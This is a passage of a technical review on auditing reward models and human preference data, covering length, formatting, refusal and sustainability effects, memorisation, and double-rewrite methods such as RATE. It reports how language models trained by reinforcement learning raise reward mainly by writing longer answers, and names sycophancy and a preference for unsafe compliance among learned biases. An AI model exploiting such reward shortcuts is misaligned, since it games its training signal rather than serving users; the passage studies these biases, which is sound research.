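Here z is the feature's weight for the pair. The published effects are changes in win rate, in percentage points, and are not comparable with the changes in win odds reported for Compar:IA. Each effect is response A's predicted win rate when A has more of the feature, minus its predicted win rate when B has more, at the same difference in length. The researchers shuffled which response counts as A, so if the response with more of the feature wins with probability p, A wins with probability p when it has more and 1 − p when B does. The effect is therefore about 2p − 1. An effect of +19 points means the response with more of the feature wins roughly 59.5% of the time, not 69%. On this scale, the strongest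 effect found by Sharma and colleagues, a 56% chance of winning, would be +12 points.

Each regression contains only one feature besides length, so overlapping features can each be credited with the same effect. On Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of lists has an effect of −48 points, and writing prose without an outline or letter template has an effect of −35 points. These surely count partly the same preference twice. Similarly, the coefficient for bold text on Compar:IA was highest when bold was the only feature in the regression. For each of five datasets, the researchers also fitted the ten strongest features jointly, with length included, and 43 of the 50 features remained significant.

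They also compared the features with the reasons that some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices. One wrote that a list format made a cycling route easier to follow. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The model was told to ignore direction, so an explanation praising a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The result supports the claim that the features capture what annotators noticed, but it does not test whether the coefficients have the right sign.

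Movva and colleagues tested how much of the choice the features capture by fitting all of a dataset's features together and comparing the predictions with those of a trained reward model. They compared the two by AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher chance of A winning for a random pair that A won than for a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The last column of the table shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

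| Dataset | Reward model | All 1,536 embedding differences | Autoencoder features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

On LMArena, about four features per pair predict votes almost as well as a reward model. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness may dominate the choice and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The 93% figure therefore applies to opinion, advice and creative writing.

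HH-RLHF stands out because GPT-4's 23 labels came within a point of a reward model on this dataset. The two results use different measures and selections of pairs, but the gap is too wide to ignore. GPT-4 had the prompt and could judge whether a response was relevant or true, while the autoencoder used only the responses. When Movva and colleagues added terms that combine prompt and response to the embedding regression, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, which recovers some of the loss. GPT-4's general preferences may account for part of the rest.

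### Length with and without the control

Movva and colleagues say that without the word-count control, "length-like" features emerge as expressed preferences. They give no numbers, and the appendix they cite instead covers whether the features stay the same with another embedding model or random seed. The size of the length effect in these seven datasets therefore remains unknown.

Some features that seem to describe length have large effects even after controlling for length. In the Tulu 3 mixture, preference data for training open models, "provides a short, minimal response" has an effect of −34 points and applies to 42% of pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, giving a brief reply without explanation has an effect of −28 points. One reason may be that a minimal response omits useful content as well as being short.

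The problem may also come from the form of the length control, which assumes that every extra word changes the log-odds by the same amount. Suppose readers instead give a bonus of 0.5 to whichever response is noticeably longer, whatever the gap. A control of 0.1 per 100 words accounts for the whole bonus at a gap of 500 words but only 0.05 of it at a gap of 50. Any feature that identifies the shorter response can then absorb the remaining 0.45. The flattening curve that Dubois and colleagues used for AlpacaEval would leave less of the length effect unexplained.

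Tulu 3 also has a feature described as "uses coherent, fluent language", with an effect of +43 points, the largest in that dataset. The feature applies to only 10% of pairs, probably because one of the responses in those pairs was garbled. If so, choosing the readable response is correct and not a sign of fluency bias.

### Preferences that change sign

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features of one don't correspond to those of another. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues picked twelve general descriptions and had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets on all twelve. Flippant jokes raise a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena and lower it on HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly prefer an informal, expressive tone, but that tone has the largest negative effect of the twelve on PRISM. Reddit users favour a critical stance that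 stresses harms, but Community Alignment annotators disfavour it.

Developers often train one reward model on a mixture of such datasets. The model's weight on jokes or informality then depends partly on how many pairs came from each dataset, so auditors who compare that weight with "human preference" have to specify which people's preferences they mean.

Annotators within a single dataset also disagree. Community Alignment has annotator identifiers, which Compar:IA lacks, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate coefficient for each annotator. The coefficients for prose over lists average −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose, which is close to the share that would have positive coefficients if the coefficients were normally distributed.

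Annotators disfavour expressions of uncertainty more consistently. Responses that express uncertainty or deflect the question lose 14 points on HH-RLHF, and responses that express uncertainty instead of answering lose 10 on PRISM. This is relevant to fluency bias, which includes a reward for confident wording. The descriptions don't separate an honest "I'm not sure" from a failure to answer. Annotators may have been penalising the failure to answer, but the researchers warn that a reward model could learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether.

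The researchers used refusals on LMArena to test whether a reward model learns a preference found in the votes. A response loses 31 points there for refusing, the largest effect in that dataset, and the strongest examples are pairs in which one chatbot declined a toxic request and the other complied. The researchers trained a small reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which a reward model must score the best response above the alternatives. It got 8.9% right, compared with 25% for guessing. They then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs with the highest weights on the refusal feature and trained again. Accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, with no significant change in the other categories. Since only those labels had changed, they must have caused much of the original failure.

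### Why sustainability loses by 34 points

On Community Alignment, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability have an effect of −34 points, which means they win about 33% of the time against responses of equal length that don't. Annotators may have objected to unrequested sustainability advice rather than to environmentalism, since 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one pair, the user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response opened by saying that sustainability should be "at the forefront of fashion choices". In another, the user asked for help building a first website and got advice about the environmental impact of an online presence.

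The way the dataset was made explains how such responses came about. A language model with instructions to express diverse values will work a value into its answer whether or not the prompt calls for one. Suppose that sustainability is relevant to 10% of the prompts where it comes up, that mentioning it wins 60% of the time on those, and that it wins 30% of the time on the rest. Overall, it wins

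0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.33,

the same as the observed rate. These made-up annotators like advice on sustainability when it helps them, and the regression still assigns them a strong dislike. To separate the two cases, an analyst could label each prompt for relevance and add the product of relevance and the feature to the regression. With the numbers above, the coefficient for irrelevant prompts would be −0.85, the product term would be +1.25, and the sum for relevant prompts would be +0.41 (from unrounded values).

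Other features of the same dataset support this reading. Leaving out community ties has an effect of +20 points, leaving out technological solutions +19, and avoiding an economic framing +14. It is hard to think of a political outlook that opposes community ties, technological solutions and economic framing, but a reader who just wanted an answer would find all three distracting. The strongest positive effect, +36 points, is for responses that give concrete suggestions and don't reframe the question in ethical or systemic terms.

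Some of the 34-point effect may well reflect annotators' attitudes to sustainability rather than its irrelevance to the prompts. The coefficient for sustainability differs significantly between countries and between political groups, and sustainability is among the five features on which individual annotators vary most. Movva and colleagues based their explanation on reading examples and did not estimate how much of the effect comes from each cause. In either case, a reward model trained on these choices may score responses lower for mentioning sustainability even when the user asked about it.

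### Principles and executable patterns

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) looks for written principles instead of numerical features. It reverses constitutional AI, in which a language model judges responses by a list of principles, and infers the list from existing judgments. A language model reads one pair of responses at a time, along with the human choice, and proposes principles that would explain that choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm merges near-duplicates, has the language model apply each principle to the other pairs, and keeps the principles that agree with the human choice more often than they contradict it. The final test is whether a language model following these principles can reproduce choices it has not seen.

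High agreement on that test may not come from the principles, because a language model asked simply to pick the better response already agrees with most people. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every choice in a human-annotated dataset. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with principles learned from 65 pairs. The principles carried information about the data, although they left about a third of the choices unexplained.

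Movva and colleagues ran both methods on five datasets and took the top ten features from each. With length controlled, 43 of the 50 features from their own method were significant, against 28 of 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. With both sets in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. The *Inverse Constitutional AI* principles tended to be broad, such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics", and they missed LMArena's preference for unsafe responses and for Markdown formatting. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the principles did better in the joint regression, with eight significant against four for the other method. The developers of one of the methods made this comparison, and it counts significant features, which is only one way to judge an explanation. Both sets kept some significant features in the joint regression, which suggests that each method finds something the other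 misses.

Neither method yields features that a program can measure exactly, as it can word count. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns as short pieces of code that return true or false for any text, such as whether it exceeds a certain length or number of list items. The language model does not see the labels. A pattern is kept if it is significantly associated with a label in one part of the data, after correction for the number of tests, and again in a held-out part.

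Ravuru and Srivastava applied this search to the six subsets of RewardBench 2 and found length and formatting signals without specifically looking for them. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest patterns concern structure rather than particular words, and length and formatting mark the rejected response. A reward model biased toward length would therefore score badly on that subset, and one that simply favored short, plain answers could score well for the wrong reason. Length also predicts the label in the Ties subset (odds ratio 2.0), as do Markdown headers in Factuality. In Safety, an apologetic refusal has an odds ratio of 161 and always marks the chosen response, the opposite of LMArena voters' preference. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

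*UNMASK* describes these findings as known reward-model biases, but it tested no reward model on RewardBench 2, so the findings are properties of the benchmark. The paper's experiments on another task show that a model may not rely on a pattern in its training data. *UNMASK* trained two kinds of language network to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second was strongly associated with contradiction (odds ratio 10). Editing such wording out of the sentences hardly changed either network's predictions.

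## Applying the same regression to a trained reward model

A pattern in the training labels may not carry over to the reward model, so an auditor has to score text with the trained model itself. This is in some ways easier than studying voters, because a reward model can score any text, always gives the same text the same score, and returns a number rather than only a choice.

### Running the audit

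The audit has six steps:

1. Choose the audit set, a fixed collection of response pairs that have human labels and that the reward model did not see in training.
2. Measure the features of both responses, such as word count and correctness, and subtract B's values from A's.
3. Score both responses with the reward model and subtract to get the reward margin.
4. Regress the reward margin on the feature differences.
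5. Fit a logistic regression of the human labels on the same feature differences, for the same pairs.
6. Compare the two sets of coefficients, and repeat both fits on resampled prompts to see how much the comparison varies by chance.

The regression in step 4 is

r_A − r_B = β₁ Δf₁ + β₂ Δf₂ + … + e,

where e is the part of the margin that the features leave unexplained. It has no constant term, because swapping A and B should simply reverse the sign of the margin. Both regressions need the same pairs because a coefficient depends on the mix of prompts and on how much the responses differ. Using the same pairs also cancels some of the confounding, though not all of it.

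Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) did a similar analysis in *SEAL*, using the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response for 19 features, including the two intended targets of training, helpfulness and harmlessness. They then regressed the reward model's scores themselves on these features, with a separate constant for each prompt. With two responses per prompt, this gives the same coefficients as step 4.

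They audited two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The earlier model was trained on other data, and the later one was also trained on HH-RLHF. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The models' scores cover similar ranges (14.0 and 14.7 points from lowest to highest), so a change of scale probably doesn't explain the fall. Training on HH-RLHF seems to have weakened the preference for eloquent text without removing it. An auditor would need step 5 to find out whether 0.81 is more weight than people give to eloquence.

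The later model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments matched the human label in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly, so some of the human labels in the second group may be doubtful. If language models tend to judge responses similarly, features labelled by one of them may predict a reward model's scores better than they predict people's choices, which would inflate the reward model's coefficients relative to the human coefficients in the audit.

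An auditor also has to decide how to handle correlated features. Revel and colleagues dropped any feature with a variance inflation factor above 5, meaning that the other features account for more than 80% of its variation. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), a study of language models that grade application letters, kept its correlated features and used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Dropping a feature leaves its effect in the coefficients of the features it resembles, while ridge tends to spread the effect among them. Keeping both features can show that evaluators treat them differently. In the 2026 study, assertive letters were usually energetic as well, yet the evaluators that rewarded assertiveness most tended to reward energy least. The auditor needs to use the same method for the human votes and the reward margins, because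 a difference in method could otherwise look like a difference in preference.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used a choice regression in a setting where they knew the true weights. They trained a language model to choose between products for 100 fictitious characters, each with random weights on five attributes such as noise and price. Logistic regression on the model's choices gave weights that correlated with the true weights at 0.82 early in training and 0.92 later. The shortfall may come partly from the model's imperfect learning and partly from the regression. This is a favourable case because the planted preferences depended only on those five attributes, whereas a reward model's score for a written answer depends on many things that an auditor has not measured.

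### Margins and soft labels

An auditor could convert each margin into a choice of A or B and reuse the logistic regression from the human votes. This can fail because the reward model's choices are deterministic. Suppose its score is exactly 1.2 points for a correct answer plus 0.4 points per 100 words, and the auditor has measured both features. The features then predict every choice perfectly, which statisticians call separation. If the winners of three pairs lead by 0.4, 1 and 2 points, the logistic formula with the true coefficients gives them probabilities of 60%, 73% and 88%. With both coefficients five times as large, the probabilities are 88%, 99.3% and 99.995%. Scaling up both coefficients always makes the observed choices more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum, and the software stops at arbitrary large values.

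Real scores also depend on properties the auditor hasn't measured. This usually prevents perfect separation, but it makes the size of the coefficients depend on how much of the score the features leave unexplained. If the unexplained part of the margin has a standard deviation of 2 points, a logistic fit to the hard choices gives length a coefficient of roughly 0.34 per 100 words. If the auditor adds better features and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the coefficient rises to about 1.4, even though the reward model is the same.

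Regressing the margin by ordinary least squares avoids both problems. Another solution is to convert each margin into a probability, σ(margin), and fit the logistic regression to these soft labels. A margin of 1 then counts as 73% of a win for A and 27% of a win for B.

Regression on soft labels, the reward model's predicted choice probabilities, is more comparable to regression on human votes than least squares on the margins is. Suppose a reward model has learned people's choice probabilities perfectly, with 0.4 points per 100 words, and that some unmeasured quality adds 2 points to the margin in half of the pairs and subtracts 2 in the other half. Least squares on the margins gives a length coefficient of 0.4. When A is 100 words longer, it wins σ(2.4), or 92%, of the human votes in half of the pairs and σ(−1.6), or 17%, in the other half. The average is 54%, which is a log-odds of only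 0.17. An auditor who compared the two coefficients would wrongly conclude that the reward model gives length more than twice the weight that people do, even though the model matches people exactly. Soft labels would also give 0.17 for the reward model, because they average over the unmeasured quality in the same way as the votes.

With soft labels, the regression hardly distinguishes a large lead from a very large one, because margins of 5 and 8 become 99.3% and 99.97%. Soft labels are also accurate only if the scores are still on the log-odds scale of the training loss, so they will be wrong if a developer has rescaled the scores.

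### How many words offset an error

Because the scale of reward scores is arbitrary, step 6 should compare ratios of coefficients. If correctness adds 1.2 points and every 100 words add 0.4, the ratio is 3, so 300 extra words offset an error. Other things equal, a wrong answer that is 400 words longer than a correct one gets the higher score.

Suppose a regression on human votes for the same pairs gives correctness a coefficient of 0.9 and length a coefficient of 0.1 per 100 words. For voters, 900 extra words then offset an incorrect answer, so relative to correctness, the reward model gives length three times the weight that people do. The averaging problem described above changes the ratio of the correctness coefficient to the length coefficient only slightly. With the same unmeasured quality, the reward model's coefficients of 1.2 and 0.4 shrink to about 0.56 and 0.17 in a logistic fit,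 but their ratio moves only from 3 to 3.3.

Ratios are unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If the 95% interval for the voters' length coefficient runs from 0.01 to 0.19, the number of words that offsets an error could be anywhere from about 470 to 9,000, even if the correctness coefficient is known exactly. It's better to divide by the correctness coefficient, which has the clearer estimate. Here 100 words are worth 0.11 of a correct answer, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21. The word counts also assume that the ninth hundred words matter as much as the first, and few audit sets contain enough long answers to check this.

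### Correlations within and across prompts

Many studies report a correlation between length and reward instead of a coefficient. If they pool responses to different prompts, the correlation may have the wrong sign. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to a factual question and three to an essay prompt:

| Prompt | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 20, 40, 60 | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 |
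| Essay | 400, 420, 440 | 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 |

Within each prompt, the score falls by 0.1 for every extra 20 words, so the correlation between length and score is −1. Across all six answers, the correlation is +0.99, because the essay prompt has both longer answers and higher scores. The training loss does not constrain the gap between prompts, so the auditor can learn almost nothing from the +0.99 about which answer the model would score higher on a given prompt. Scores can also rise strongly with length within each prompt but show no correlation with it across the pooled answers.

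*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) makes the within-prompt comparison for human ratings. Of all the features in the analysis, length had the strongest association with people's ratings when the prompt, the chatbot and the response's position were held fixed. Length also kept its positive coefficient in later turns, where the same chatbot wrote both responses. This agrees with the positive length coefficients in the arena votes, so a positive length coefficient in a reward model is not by itself evidence that the model departs from human choices. However, the features predicted little in those later turns, where using the weights from the first turn together identified the preferred response in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs.

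### Several graders in one regression

Fitting people and the reward model separately leaves the auditor to work out whether two coefficients really differ. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describe a regression that covers all graders at once. Their graders are people and language models acting as judges, and their data are simulated. For pairwise choices, the model is

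log-odds(A wins) = β₀ + chatbot-pair term + grader term + β_g × length difference,

where each grader g has its own length coefficient β_g. The model treats these coefficients as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and estimates both from the data. Here μ is the average length preference across graders, and σ is how much graders vary.

Because the graders share a distribution, those with few votes get estimates closer to the average, which helps keep an auditor from overreacting to a noisy result. Suppose the average length coefficient is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between graders. A grader whose own votes give 0.8 with a standard error of 0.4 gets a combined estimate of 0.32. With sixteen times as many votes, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the combined estimate rises to 0.68.

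It can also hide the difference between graders that the audit is meant to detect. If the only graders are a crowd of voters and one reward model, the shared distribution pulls their two coefficients together, and two graders are too few to estimate σ well. The method is better suited to comparing many annotators or many reward models. A reward model's hard choices can also cause separation here. The priors would keep the coefficients finite but would also largely determine their size, so soft labels remain the safer input.

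*Skewed Score* also suggests deciding in advance which differences are too small to matter. A common threshold for a standardised effect is about 0.18 on the log-odds scale, enough to move a 50% chance of being chosen to 54.5%. If the whole interval for the difference between the reward model and the voters lies within ±0.18, the auditor can treat the two as equivalent on that feature.

### Length and reward in three datasets

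In *A Long Way to Go*, an early and detailed study of length in reward models, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between long-form answers to questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with answers ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses under different instructions, one of which might ask for unhelpful output, so the labels don't come from human choices.

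The researchers then used each reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning. They grouped answers by length in 20-token intervals and compared the average reward in each group before and after training. This showed how much of the gain in reward was not due to longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer has the better label | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
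| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Within-prompt correlation of length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same, with a stronger penalty for drifting | 15% | 57% | 19% |

On WebGPT, almost the whole reward gain came from writing longer answers. The remaining 2% is less certain than it looks, because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length, which left little to compare. In the run with a stronger penalty, which has more overlap, that share is 15%. Stack's answers were near the length limit from the start, so the language model had less room to gain reward by writing more. Longer answers may also have contained more information, and grouping answers by length credits any reward for that information to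 length.

The correlation of 0.72 and the 55.7% measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the WebGPT reward model greatly exaggerates the labels' preference for length. The correlation describes how closely the score follows length, which depends on what else the model has learned. A reward model that had learned only length would have a correlation of 1, even if it gave length exactly the weight that the labels support. The WebGPT model was only about six points more accurate than always picking the longer answer, so its score would probably correlate strongly with length even if its length coefficient were well calibrated. To show exaggeration, an auditor would have to compare coefficients. The effect on training is much the same whether or not the model exaggerates the preference, since a language model can raise its reward only through properties that the reward model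 has learned to score.

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |,

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models acting as judges then compared the trained models with the starting ones. The length formula won 56%, 59% and 64% of these comparisons on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, and the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. On this test, a reward model trained on up to 100,000 comparisons was worth about as much as a token counter.

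The judges may favour long answers themselves, which would raise both methods' win rates, but a further baseline suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than the length formula on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Removing the penalty for drifting also lowered the formula's win rate on those datasets, to 53% and 51%. The researchers suspect that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the language model has to lengthen its answers with more descriptive content.

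Later reward models still depend on style. The RM-Bench benchmark pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted. The unmodified reward model in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) ranked 87.6% of the easy pairs correctly but only 42.0% of the hard ones. In its review of earlier work, *DynaCF* (2026) also lists confidence markers and template-like phrases as suspected shortcuts, both relevant to fluency bias.

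Some tests give more favourable results. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the better response is the one that meets a particular user's stated needs. The researchers used a language model to reword every response without changing its meaning, and report that the reward models' preferences persisted. Those preferences evidently did not depend on exact phrasing, though the result covers only one kind of pair.

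### Why a model's weights depart from its labels

A reward model can prefer longer answers even when its training labels do not favour them. Singhal and colleagues balanced the labels by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every length gap. The within-prompt correlation between length and reward fell to about zero on WebGPT and Stack, but on RLCD it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. RLCD's balanced labels no longer favoured length as such, so the remaining preference must have had another source, perhaps other features that accompany length or the way the network learns.

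Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, a paper presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, examined how the training loss distributes its corrections. The final layer of a reward model receives a list of numbers h, the network's representation of the response, and computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. For a pair in which the chosen response leads by d points, the correction to the weights of this layer has size

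(1 − σ(d)) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖.

The first factor is the prediction error, which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The second is the distance between the two representations. For the rest of the network, the researchers derive an upper bound of the same form, assuming that the representation changes smoothly with the network's weights.

Suppose the model wrongly scores the rejected response 1 point higher than the chosen one, and their representations are 2 units apart. The correction is the prediction error times the distance, or 0.73 × 2 = 1.5. If another pair is correctly ordered by 1 point but its representations are 10 units apart, its correction is 0.27 × 10 = 2.7, almost twice as large, although the model has less to learn from it. The researchers found that corrections grew with distance even among pairs with nearly the same prediction error. On the RewardBench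 benchmark, reasoning pairs, which may differ by a single wrong step, had the smallest distances and the weakest corrections.

Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the ratio of the pair's distance to a running average. Across two language models and two training sets, accuracy on reasoning rose by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points, and average accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points.

The correction also grows with distance in ordinary logistic regression, which still finds the best-fitting coefficients if training continues to the optimum. But developers usually stop training a reward model after a few passes through the data, and h changes throughout. Pairs that are far apart therefore have more influence on which distinctions the network learns.

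Xie and colleagues grouped their pairs by task, so the link to length is an inference. If a 50-word answer and a 500-word answer have very different representations, such pairs would dominate training, and the network might learn to score length before it learned to detect errors. The RM-Bench results suggest that this accounts for little of the problem. NormBT raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 29.5% to 32.5% and lowered it on the easy pairs from 84.6% to 83.8%, so most of the gap between them remained.

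Memorisation can also make the weights depart from the labels. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same data, so that each preference pair was in the training data of 20 models but not the other five. For each pair, they compared the average probability that each group gave to the chosen response. If the average is 95% for the models that trained on the pair and 30% for the others, the difference of 65 percentage points measures how much the models memorised that pair. They did this for PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, then looked for features that predict the difference.

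On PRISM, the identity of the chatbot that wrote each response was among the strongest predictors. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of particular chatbots and score it highly. People also preferred those chatbots on average, so this shortcut often picked the preferred response. When a less favoured chatbot had written the better response, the reward models tended to rank the pair correctly only if it was in their training data. In Community Alignment, a single language model wrote every response, so the shortcut was unavailable, and the reward models memorised the choices of annotators from a second wave of recruitment.

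Similarly, the reward models relied on length and complexity more for unseen pairs than for pairs they had trained on, because they had memorised the exceptions. On PRISM, the pairs that they ranked correctly only after training on them were often ones in which people had chosen a very brief response, sometimes a single word. A reward model can therefore fit training labels that sometimes favour short answers and still apply a simple preference for length to new text.

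These results come from small reward models with 1 billion parameters, although a scaled-down experiment at 3 billion gave similar results. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data to make memorisation visible, even though performance on held-out data was best after one. They present their findings as associations, not as proof of what the networks compute.

Even so, the findings affect how an auditor should carry out the first two steps. A reward model may apply its length preference less strongly to pairs it has memorised, so an audit on training pairs can underestimate that preference. The later model was trained on the HH-RLHF pairs that Revel and colleagues scored, so its coefficient of 0.81 for eloquence may also be too low. The auditor should also record which chatbot wrote each response and add a term for each chatbot to both regressions, as Zilinskas and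 colleagues did for the French votes.

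## Response pairs edited to change one feature

A regression on naturally occurring pairs can only adjust for properties that the auditor has measured. But a reward model can score any text, so the auditor can also change one feature of a response and score both versions, which form an edited pair. Suppose the original scores 3.1 points and a version with 100 extra words scores 3.5. If nothing else about the answer has changed, the extra words raised the score by 0.4 points, and the auditor needs no control variables.

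The method depends on each edit changing only one feature. An audit needs hundreds of edits, so researchers use language models to write them, but these models rarely change only the feature they were asked to change.

### What else a rewrite changes

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o make answers longer or shorter and told it to change nothing else. One answer, from a collection of explanations for laypeople called ELI5, claimed that wrapping things in foil "will definitely keep them form heating" in the sun. GPT-4o lengthened the answer and also corrected "form" to "from". When told to shorten the result, it wrote that foil "can keep them from heating up" because it reflects. The final answer was short again, but it no longer had the typo, and its claim was less certain and now came with a reason.

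*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample pair for length. The short version lists three benefits of exercise in ten words. The long version recommends at least 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day, mentions cortisol, refers to "muscular fortification" and says that people "may" benefit. If a reward model scored the long version higher, the reason could be the word count, the detail, the technical vocabulary or the hedging. Lengthening a response can also introduce mistakes, especially in mathematics.

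Some of these changes are hard to avoid, because a text usually gets longer by saying more. Others, such as fixing typos, come from the rewriter's habits and have nothing to do with length. Rewriting the text a second time can remove the influence of these habits.

### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, rather than with the original. If the original is short, GPT-4o lengthens it and then shortens the lengthened version. The two rewrites differ in length, but GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both.

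Write Re(y, long) for the lengthened version of response y, Re(y, short) for the shortened one, and r for the reward score. The estimated effect of length for one response is

- r( Re(y, long) ) − r( Re(Re(y, long), short) ) if y is short,
- r( Re(Re(y, short), long) ) − r( Re(y, short) ) if y is long.

Both lines subtract the score of a short text from that of a long one. The RATE estimate is the average over all responses.

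Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. In one version of the test, they put typos into 30% of the words in reviews that start with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. Two of the reviews received these scores:

| Original review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
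| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4 points for starting with a vowel. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, or −1.0 on average. This estimate is still wrong because GPT-4o also fixed the typos when it changed the opening word. RATE compares each review's two rewrites, which gives 0 and −0.1, or −0.05 on average. In the full experiment, the first two methods became less accurate as the researchers added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

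To see why the errors cancel, suppose the score is a sum of two parts: g, which depends on the feature and on content that rewriting never alters, and h, which depends on side properties such as typos. For a short original, the two comparisons give

- rewrite minus original: g(long) − g(short) + h(first rewrite) − h(original),
- rewrite minus second rewrite: g(long) − g(short) + h(first rewrite) − h(second rewrite).

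The auditor wants to measure the effect g(long) − g(short). In the second line, the h terms cancel on average if both rewrites have the same typical side properties, but in the first line they cancel only if the original already had those properties.

The derivation assumes that side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when lengthening as when shortening. It also assumes that the score is the sum of its two parts, which fails if, for example, typos lower a reward model's score more in long answers than in short ones. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the average is correct apart from sampling error.

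The assumption about direction is doubtful for length. A rewriter typically adds detail when lengthening a response and removes it when shortening one, so the effect of that detail doesn't cancel. The estimate combines the effect of the extra words with the effect of the content they usually carry, and only part of it may be length bias.

Even so, using the second rewrite can greatly change the estimated effect of length. The paper prints eight randomly sampled ELI5 answers with their scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model. The longer versions score an average of 0.019 points higher when originals are compared with first rewrites, but only 0.002 points higher when first rewrites are compared with second rewrites. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect of length, but in these eight the first comparison mostly measured something other than length, probably the cleaner writing.

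Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. In their tests of several reward models, the difference between the average scores of long and short responses was much larger than the RATE estimate. However, that naive comparison has no control variables and, on ELI5, pools answers to different prompts, so its failure is weak evidence about how a regression within prompts would perform. Their result for a reward model built to correct an earlier model's biases, including length bias, is more useful to an auditor. By the RATE estimate, the newer model had improved less on length than the naive comparison indicated, and it may have begun to penalise complex answers.

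An auditor can also measure how the side changes affect the score by comparing the original with the second rewrite. Both have the same value of the feature, so any consistent gap between their scores comes from rewriting. For the review with typos, the gap is 2.0 points. The auditor still needs to read the texts, because some features make no sense for some responses. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the final question was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

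### Five suspected biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to compare reward models with people on five features:

- length;
- structure, mainly lists instead of prose;
- jargon, or technical terms that the question doesn't call for;
- sycophancy;
- vagueness, or many broad statements instead of a few specific ones.

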